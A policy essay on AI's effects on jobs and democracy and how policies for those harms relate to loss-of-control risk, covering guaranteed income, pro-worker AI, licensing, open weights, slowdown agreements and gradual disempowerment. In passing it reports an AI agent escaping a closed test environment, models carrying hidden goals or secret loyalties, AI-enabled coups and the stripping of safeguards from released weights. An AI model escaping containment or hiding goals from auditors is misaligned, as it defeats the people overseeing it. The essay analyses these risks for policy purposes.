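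Cash payments reach people whatever their work history. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group who got $50 a month. Few people, then, gave up work, but paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP.

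A government could instead give everyone a share of the profits from capital. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced employment overall, though more people worked part-time. If AI moved income from wages to profits, the dividends of a national fund would rise as wages fell. But Alaska's dividend has usually been only one or two thousand dollars, so it is weak evidence of what people would do if dividends replaced their wages.

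Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, thinks creating jobs should take priority over giving people cash. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff, and that a monthly cheque doesn't give them that bargaining power. His plan would also reach people who were never hired. It would help least if AI could do most of the new jobs too, which is the outcome he wants to avoid.

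### Making people cheaper to keep

Some policies are meant to prevent job losses instead of compensating workers afterwards. Employers in many countries pay more tax when they hire a person than when they buy a machine. Suppose a tax adds 25 per cent to the cost of a clerk and 5 per cent to the cost of software. A firm can pay a clerk $80,000 or buy software for $90,000. With tax, the clerk costs $100,000 and the software $94,500, so the firm buys the software even though it costs more before tax. If both rates were 15 per cent, the clerk would cost $92,000 and the software $103,500, so the firm would keep the clerk.

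Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, calculated that the best tax rates in their model would raise American employment by about 4 per cent. That is a large effect for a tax reform, but it comes from a model, not a trial. Equal taxes also save only the jobs for which software costs about as much as a worker, or more. If the software in the example cost $40,000, the firm would buy it at any equal tax rate.

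Workers with bargaining power can negotiate over how their employer uses AI. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. The strike worked because the studios still needed writers. If a company can do without its staff, a union's gains may lead managers to automate sooner and may leave fewer vacancies for young people outside the union.

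### Acemoglu's proposals

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, wants governments to influence the kinds of AI that companies build. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They compare two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One gives instructions so detailed that an untrained person can follow them, which makes trained mechanics unnecessary. The other suggests tests and handles paperwork for a trained mechanic, who can then diagnose harder faults. Both tools could keep aircraft flying, but only the second is pro-worker, because it makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

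Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies have incentives to build AI that automates work, even when AI that helps workers would be useful. Skilled workers whom a firm can't easily replace often earn more than they could elsewhere. A firm that automates their work can keep that extra pay for its shareholders, so it may choose automation even when this lowers total output. Large AI developers already sell automation, and start-ups build what those developers or their customers will buy. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI researchers have long aimed to build systems that outdo people instead of helping them.

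They propose nine kinds of policy. Several use money that the government already spends. It pays for 43 per cent of American health care, for example, so it could change its payment rules to favour tools that let nurses do more. There is a precedent: after a 2009 law offered hospitals money for adopting electronic records and penalised those that didn't, use rose from about 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all of them within a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues would also:

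- hire AI experts into government, fund research on tools that work well with people, and award prizes to competing developers;
- tax labour and capital equally;
- enforce competition law against dominant AI companies;
- give workers a say in how employers use AI, and some control over the use of their expertise to train it;
- relax licensing rules that stop, say, nurses from doing work that AI tools would enable them to do.

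Acemoglu also proposes a stronger safety net and more redistribution in his 2026 book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*.

The economist Joshua Gans finds the idea of pro-worker AI confused. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he points out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that lets more people do skilled work expands their abilities but lowers the pay of those who already had the skill. Universal schooling did the same to people who could read when few others could, yet schools are not generally considered anti-worker. Gans also thinks that it is too hard to predict which tools will help workers and that the nine policies have no obvious connection to a specific market failure. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) agrees,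 citing cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. But it accepts a role for government in training, competition and safety nets.

Gans is right about the definition, which a grant officer would struggle to apply. He is less convincing on market failure, because a firm that accepts lower output to take its workers' extra pay is a clear example of one. The objection about prediction also affects some of the nine policies much more than others, because officials have to guess what a tool will do when they choose between research projects but not when they set equal tax rates.

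A more serious difficulty is timing. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that AI able to do nearly everything people do is still distant. If it arrived in three years, tools that make mechanics more valuable would soon be useless because mechanics would no longer be employed, and only the last row of the table would matter much.

### Protecting jobs and keeping control

Someone who feared only loss of control would have almost no reason to support unemployment insurance, wage insurance, retraining or cash payments for everyone. Workers with secure incomes might accept slower AI development more readily because they would depend less on the economic growth it brings, but workers in danger of losing their jobs might push even harder for a slowdown. A guess about which effect is larger would be a poor basis for safety policy. Giving people shares in AI profits might even make voters reluctant to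 stop a dangerous but profitable system.

This person has a modest reason to support equal taxes, because a company that still employs people who understand its work can notice when an AI system goes wrong and keep operating after switching it off. But the tax would apply to the clerk's software as much as to anything dangerous. Trout's fee on large training runs is much closer to what this person would choose.

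For preventing a loss of control over AI, workers' bargaining power matters most in a few workplaces, such as frontier laboratories, where an engineer with enough of it can refuse to release an unsafe model and keep her job. Stronger unions in offices and warehouses would help far less with this risk, except perhaps where staff can refuse to hand important decisions to a system they don't trust.

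Of the labour policies, pro-worker AI is the one that people who fear loss of control have most reason to support, because it favours systems that need a person to make the decisions, and they worry most about systems that don't. The benefit depends on whether these tools replace more autonomous ones or are sold alongside them. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the US government spent about $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Companies are spending hundreds of billions on equipment, so public grants alone are unlikely to change the industry's direction. A person who feared only loss of control would support the grants but would want direct limits on autonomous systems first.

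### Persuasion and disclosure

Acemoglu connected his two concerns when he told Lichtenberg that he doubted liberal democracy could survive if 50 to 70 per cent of people became jobless and felt dispensable. AI can also weaken democracy in several more direct ways, which call for different laws.

Chatbots can change political opinions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to one that favoured Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect researchers had measured for television-style adverts in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland the effect was around 10 points. The experiment shows that AI could influence an election. It doesn't show that AI has done so,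 because the participants had agreed to have the conversation, which most voters might not, and a shift in an opinion score is not the same as a changed vote.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Developers can measure persuasiveness and accuracy before release, so testing has some value here. But a high persuasiveness score will make a model more attractive to a campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot.

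Disclosure rules require campaigns and companies to label AI-generated material, tell people when they are talking to a machine, or reveal who paid for a message. Labels alone may not protect anyone. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI. People who saw a label generally believed it, but the arguments persuaded them as much as they persuaded people who saw no label. Rules that require the sponsor to be named are probably more useful, because journalists and opponents can then find the message and answer it.

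Anyone who fears losing control of AI has some reason to want rules that require AI-generated messages to be labeled. An AI system with its own goals might try to achieve them by persuading people, and knowing that a message came from a machine would help investigators trace it. This reason is fairly weak, because a system that had escaped its developer wouldn't label its messages.

### Surveillance

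East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people full-time to watch a population of 16 million, and relied on even more informers. Few governments could afford that. AI removes much of the cost because software can transcribe calls, recognise faces and read messages continuously. Employers already use AI for surveillance. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a call-centre company in Colombia whose software monitors employees through cameras in their homes and sends managers screenshots of anyone eating at their desk or looking at a phone.

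Laws can make surveillance somewhat harder again. Requiring a judge's warrant for each search makes police justify it, even when the search itself takes no effort. Limits on how long agencies may keep data, and on combining records across agencies, make it harder to assemble a file on everyone. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person. These measures would be just as necessary if the software never made a mistake, because accuracy prevents wrongful arrests but doesn't protect a dissident whom the system identifies correctly.

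The risk of losing control of AI gives little reason to support privacy laws. A rogue system with access to a national surveillance network would be more dangerous than one without it, but someone worried about that could ask for better computer security instead. They might also want the state to watch AI developers more closely, and would support privacy laws only if they allowed that.

### Private power

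A company whose chatbot answers millions of people's political questions could favour one party without lying, by choosing which facts to mention. A few very profitable companies can also spend heavily on lobbying. Roytburg reports that American profit margins reached a record 14.9 per cent of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, and that Daco thinks AI has so far mainly increased concentration.

Competition law deals with the companies' power directly. Regulators can block a dominant developer from buying a promising rival, stop it from selling below cost to drive out competitors, or make it easier for customers to switch. Acemoglu and colleagues want stricter control of mergers and predatory pricing to help workers, because new companies might sell something other than automation. Voters worried about democracy can support the same measures even if they expect no effect on jobs. Certifying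 that the dominant company's model is safe would not address either concern.

Someone who feared only loss of control would neither clearly support nor clearly oppose competition law as a whole. A small number of developers is easier to supervise, but each one is harder for a government to resist. Having more developers might give governments alternatives to an irresponsible company, or it might pressure every developer to hurry. This person's view would therefore depend on the particular merger.

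### Governments that misuse AI

Governments can use AI to avoid responsibility as well as to gain power. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, writes that the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school, killing more than 100 children. He also cites Israeli officers who testified that they felt morally absolved of civilian deaths because a machine had selected the target. Better testing might have shown the US military how often its system was wrong, but it wouldn't make an officer feel responsible for checking. Grossman argues that societies already have proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology, and that apocalyptic fears are a convenient distraction for people who oppose using those methods.

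AI could also free rulers from their dependence on other people. Anyone who wants to imprison opponents or ignore an election needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could seize power if AI systems did that work instead. A model that obeyed every instruction from its legitimate owner would be especially useful to such a group, so developers who made AI more obedient would also make a country more dependent on the people giving the orders.

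Courts and legislatures are the main protection. A legislature can require the armed forces to name an officer accountable for each strike, demand records of what an AI system recommended, and refuse to fund systems it considers too dangerous. A court can overturn an unlawful benefit decision or order a prisoner's release. These powers depend on officials obeying, so the protections have to be in place before AI lets a government manage without the people who would object.

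Someone who fears only loss of control has a much stronger reason to support these institutions than any other policy on democracy. Every frontier AI law needs someone to enforce it, and a president who could ignore the courts could also exempt a favoured developer from safety rules. Auditing models also serves both concerns. Davidson and colleagues worry that developers could give a model a secret loyalty to one person, and auditors would look for such a loyalty with many of the same methods they would use to find a hidden goal of the model's own.

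Even so, the two people would draft different laws. The person worried about democracy would want independent judges to hear cases about elections, protests and newspapers as well as AI. The person worried about loss of control would need only judges who could order a developer to hand over its test results or stop a training run. If that person were planning for the next one to three years, they might not wait for wider constitutional reform.

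## Policies for one risk that make another worse

Most policies on jobs and democracy do little to prevent loss of control, but they don't make it more likely. A few other policies reduce one AI risk but increase another. These conflicts are the strongest evidence against a single policy for every risk, though better drafting can often remove them.

### Who may download a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, as researchers did to Meta's model for about $200. Once developers publish the weights, they lose control of the model, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A government that fears misuse therefore has reason to stop developers from publishing the weights of their most dangerous models. People could then use those models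 only through the few companies that run them, and those companies could raise prices, monitor customers or refuse to serve them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against "nonproliferation", by which they mean policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as developer licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They would rely instead on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and keep working. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control.

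In their view, keeping AI in few hands creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on keeping weights secret may also neglect the other defences it would need if somebody stole them. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their employees can examine those models closely enough for some kinds of safety research.

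Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would last. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government determined to preserve that lead might have to restrict downloads, then paid access, and eventually published research. They would rather invest in defences that work whatever tool the attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people to report software flaws, and testing the security of hospitals and power grids.

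In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals could backfire. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government should help however AI develops. But open models and competition between developers, which they favour for ordinary AI, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They call this tension "inescapable" and recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

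The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that giving AI to defenders doesn't help if their AI is misaligned too. It also denies that people like its members want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone. It expects companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones do, so it would focus on restraining companies or on treaties between countries, which it argues would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control.

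*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later reply, puts more weight on biological weapons. An AI system doesn't need goals of its own to be catastrophic if it lets anyone with a computer design a deadly pathogen. Its author still accepts that the case for resilience may hold even if AI turns out to be far from normal.

The comparison with banks is persuasive when the danger comes from a bank's customers, but less reassuring to someone who fears the banks themselves or the government that gives them orders. The AI Futures Project's preference for restraining companies first is sensible, but it may only postpone the conflict. If a company's model becomes dangerous in January and open models catch up in June, the government has until June to decide whether to restrict open models too.

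Delaying a model's release by a few months can help defenders a lot in some cases and very little in others. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software, and engineers can fix 250 a month. If the developer gives the engineers the model first and waits four months before publishing its weights, they can fix all 1,000 flaws before attackers get the model. A four-month delay would help much less against a newly designed pathogen, because nobody would know which vaccine to make. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that evaluating models before release could give defenders useful time.

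Careful policy design can remove much of the conflict. A government could restrict only models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities, give hospitals and outside researchers early access, and lift the restriction once defences are ready. But if a model would let an amateur start a pandemic and no defence is in sight, somebody has to keep it from the public indefinitely, which gives them a great deal of power.

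Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the U.S. federal government only a narrow way to regulate open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

### A government that can stop a release

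Requiring government approval for new models could help prevent a catastrophe, but it would also let officials favour one company over another or influence what millions of people learn from a chatbot. The case for approval is that a company can't pay for the worst disasters or recall a model that criminals have copied, so someone needs the power to block a dangerous model before its release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that even Anthropic has argued that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments.

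In 2026, the United States acquired something close to an approval system without Congress passing a law. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to unreleased models. The legal publication Lawfare reports that an earlier draft offered the government 90 days of access before release. The final order cut this to at most 30 and stated that it did not create any compulsory licensing.

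Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam recounts. It restored them on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for permission to launch it widely.

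The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both conclude that these steps amount to de facto licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner still couldn't establish which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

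The Center for American Progress imagines how a president could abuse this power. He could give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the opposition. He could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Or he could secretly make a model's release depend on the political content of its answers.

These abuses are hypothetical, but the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models when it imposed the export controls. Transformer suspects the dispute mattered more than the danger, while the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Because the government's criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell a justified ban from retaliation.

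Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made participation compulsory. Her criticism need not conflict with fears of presidential power, because a compulsory system with published rules could leave officials less room for favouritism than a voluntary one with secret rules.

The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the decision. The table lists these safeguards and two others: published criteria and equal early access.

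| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Drawback for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Inventing a reason to block one company | Developers may train models to pass the test |
| Disclosure of each decision | Secret demands about a model's answers | Details could help attackers |
| Court review | Retaliation against a critic | A judge may misjudge technical evidence |
| Automatic expiry | Keeping a ban for political reasons | The danger may outlast the ban |
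| Vote in Congress to overrule | Acting against the wishes of most legislators | Companies may lobby to release a dangerous model |
| Equal early access | Giving one party or company a head start | More people could leak the model |

None of these drawbacks seems serious enough to justify secret and unlimited power. A president could block a dangerous model immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards. The safeguards would fail only if he ignored the courts and Congress, and a president who did that might also ignore a law that gave him no such power.

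### Federal law and state law

Anthropic's proposal would have restrained the government much more tightly. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That standard would make political abuse difficult, but it would also make it difficult to stop a system that gave no warning, because officials couldn't show that the danger was imminent.

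The draft would also have overridden some state laws, so a bill about catastrophe could have removed protections against present harms. After the leak, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Three hypothetical clauses show how much the wording matters.

| Clause in a federal law | California's and New York's catastrophe laws | Colorado's law on automated decisions |
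|---|---|---|
| States may not regulate AI | Overridden | Overridden |
| States may not regulate catastrophic risks from frontier models | Overridden | Remains |
| States may add to the federal duties | Remain | Remains |

The best argument for overriding state laws is that developers generally train one model for the whole country. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting incidents. If all fifty states had their own deadlines and definitions, safety staff could spend much of their time on paperwork that didn't improve safety. A federal agency could also employ specialists whom a small state couldn't afford.

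These are good reasons to have one set of rules for frontier models, but not to cancel Colorado's law. A federal test for bioweapons would not help a job applicant who lost the right to an explanation. The second clause in the table would give developers a uniform rule without taking away her protection, so careful drafting can remove this conflict almost completely.

Such a clause could also reduce protection against catastrophe if a weak federal law replaced California's and New York's laws. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The third clause would avoid this loss of protection by making federal law a minimum, but it would give up the uniformity that companies want.

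The remaining difficulty is political, because companies might support a strong federal safety law only if it also frees them from state rules on hiring or chatbots. Someone who expects an AI takeover within three years might accept that bargain, while someone who just missed out on a job because of a biased hiring tool probably wouldn't. They would disagree even if both thought the law's safety rules were excellent.

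### Agreements to slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals without making the world much safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories value each outcome in dollars, including their own losses in a disaster. If both slow down, each gets $9 billion. If both race, each gets $6 billion. If only one races, it gets $11 billion and the other gets $3 billion. Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets $3 billion less than if both had slowed down.

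An enforceable agreement to slow down would solve the problem, but it would have the same structure as a price-fixing cartel, in which each seller gains if all keep prices high but is tempted to undercut the others. Competition law exists partly to stop such agreements, and it also helps protect democracy from private power. A slowdown may also hurt customers, who would wait longer for better products.

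On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

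Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of a secret deal. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. American law generally protects competitors who jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. A private pact would be much riskier legally. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors may not justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

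On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that they be required to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI didn't propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

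It did suggest a measure, called perplexity, of how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. At one in four, its perplexity is 4, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor their models well enough.

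Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered to cooperate but doubted that this measure was enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that the measure covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to write code and solve science problems. A company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

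A limit on capability need not protect the largest companies, because if the leader has to stop at a certain level, its rivals can catch up and customers may soon have more companies to choose from. The conditions for exceeding the limit are a greater danger to competition. If the leading companies decide which safeguards are adequate, they could choose ones that only they can afford. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed the limits, also praises competition for preventing a concentration of power.

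OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put forward a version in which each company would adopt the common limits individually. This may be legally safer than a binding pact, but it does less to solve the original problem, because a company can abandon its own promise when a rival gets ahead.

A government could help by telling companies what they may discuss. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could allow companies to share test results and safety methods but forbid discussion of prices or customers. It could also require them to publish the limits and let new companies help set them. A government would probably have to enforce the limits itself to make them binding. That would largely remove the problem with competition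 law, but it would give officials the same power over releases that the Trump administration has been using in secret.

### Speeding up for growth and jobs

Policies for present problems can also make catastrophe more likely. A government worried about weak growth can relax safety checks, or it can subsidise data centres or lower their electricity prices, giving developers more computing power to train more dangerous models. Fear of falling behind adds to the pressure to adopt such policies. Lawfare reports that the loudest public objection to Trump's draft order was that reviewing models would slow American developers in their race with China.

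There are serious arguments for developing AI faster. Growth raises tax revenue, which can pay for unemployment benefits, and better AI may lead to new medicines. A country whose developers are well ahead can also pause when a test goes wrong without losing its lead. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader is willing to pause, and subsidies may prompt rivals to speed up too. Pachocki has written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

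Companies that want a slowdown are still speeding up. An independent monitoring group found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This suggests that a government can't count on a company's safety concerns to offset the effect of extra money, though it doesn't show that subsidies caused the acceleration.

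Speeding up AI development may not even protect jobs. Suppose a tax break attracts a data centre that employs 2,000 builders for two years and 150 permanent staff. If its owner uses it to sell software that replaces 1,000 clerks, the tax break has eliminated more lasting jobs than it created, unless the savings lead to new jobs elsewhere.

A subsidy adds to the danger only if it changes what companies do. Paying for a data centre that a company was already going to build adds neither risk nor jobs. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the US programme to promote AI exports should serve national strategy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway.

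Governments can reduce the conflict by choosing what to subsidise. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend training workers, opening up government data and improving the electricity grid, so that more people can benefit from AI. Training and data mostly help people use existing models, while a better grid also helps developers train new ones. Grants for hiring carers or teachers would create jobs and hardly affect frontier models.

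A government could also require developers to accept safety tests in return for a subsidy, but companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment may decline the money. If the government wants growth that only more capable models could bring, getting it sooner leaves less time to make those models safe.

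## Whether present harms can add up to a catastrophe

Someone who fears only a sudden loss of control over AI has little reason to support unemployment insurance or privacy laws. That would change if lost jobs and weakened democracy could themselves lead to permanent disaster. People with near-term and long-term concerns would then be worrying about earlier and later stages of the same process, and some policies against present harms would also help prevent a catastrophe.

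### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. For example, in one thought experiment, a superintelligent system instructed to make paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission is trivial but the total may do irreversible damage.

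Her illustration takes place in 2040, after five kinds of harm have been growing for years. Their initials spell MISTER.

- Manipulation: deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell genuine messages from fakes.
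- Surveillance and the erosion of trust: democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income.
- Rights infringement: AI systems single people out for unfair scrutiny, and nobody has to answer for it.

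Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left citizens too suspicious of one another to help restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail under the strain, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the way Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic only partly supports her reply. It showed that a shock can reach every country, but most economies recovered within a few years.

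The scenario also doesn't show how much the earlier harms contributed, because the blackout would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The argument is more plausible as a claim about recovery. People who trust official announcements and can afford a week without wages would probably cope better with the same blackout.

### Losing influence without a collapse

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a less dramatic route to catastrophe in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people because they depend on people's contributions. Companies pay and train workers because they need their labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and enough consent that most people obey the law. As AI replaces these contributions, companies and governments have less reason to look after the people who used to make them.

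*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of both accounts, describes how Kulveit and colleagues apply this to three areas. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in business decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient AI-run bureaucracy governs with little democratic participation.

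The cultural part of the argument is the least familiar. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical forum post, credits Kulveit and colleagues with a good point about it. Until now, a society whose ideas stopped people from working or staying alive would lose out to other societies. If machines did the work, such ideas could spread without making the society poorer.

Failures in one area can worsen failures in others. People without wages have less money for newspapers and political parties, so they find it harder to resist a government that ignores them. That government can then let companies automate faster, and AI-written news can persuade people that nothing is wrong.

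In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued that people could lose control of their future even if every AI faithfully followed its operator's goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humans might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any real say over civilisation's direction.

### From lost jobs to lost political influence

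Suppose a government raises $1 trillion a year, $800 billion from workers' wages and spending and $200 billion from companies. If a tenth of the workers stopped working, the government would lose about $80 billion, so it has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, trained and reasonably content.

Now suppose companies replace most of their staff with AI. Workers provide only $100 billion in tax, and five AI companies provide the other $900 billion in equal shares. The government would lose $10 billion if a tenth of the remaining workers stopped working, but $180 billion if one of the companies moved abroad, so the finance minister would have a strong reason to listen to that company.

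The companies ask the government to weaken competition law, and it agrees. It also buys AI to do the work of tax inspectors, police analysts and clerks, which saves money but leaves fewer officials who could refuse an unlawful order. People still vote, but whichever party wins depends on the same five companies. If a later government postpones an election, citizens can protest, but they can't hurt it by going on strike or withholding their taxes.

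The process could start before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. For example, a newspaper whose editors accept an AI's choice of stories might publish faster and more cheaply than one whose editors choose for themselves. If the AI's choices reflect values the editors don't share, the newspaper's success will spread those values. The study distinguishes such episodes from gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions.

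For the chain to end in permanent disaster, AI has to replace most human labour, institutions have to respond to their need for people more than to votes and law, and the decline has to be irreversible. Someone might think AI is 60 per cent likely to replace most labour. If it did, they might see a 40 per cent chance that institutions would stop serving people, and then a 30 per cent chance that nobody could reverse this. They should put the whole sequence at about 7 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but a sequence of uncertain steps is always less likely than its least likely step.

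### Whether AI replaces most labour

The job figures so far show trouble for young people in some occupations but no clear fall in total employment. They offer limited reassurance, because replacement could be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, describes two patterns. In one, firms gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. In the other, some firms use only people and others only machines, and the all-human firms disappear once machine production becomes cheaper.

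Suppose a firm of human accountants can audit a small company for $1,000. If AI firms charge $1,500, or even $1,001, the accountants keep their customers and their employment figures look healthy. If the AI firms' price falls to $999, the accountants could lose all their customers. Real customers would switch less abruptly, but a government that waited for a steady decline in jobs might still not see one.

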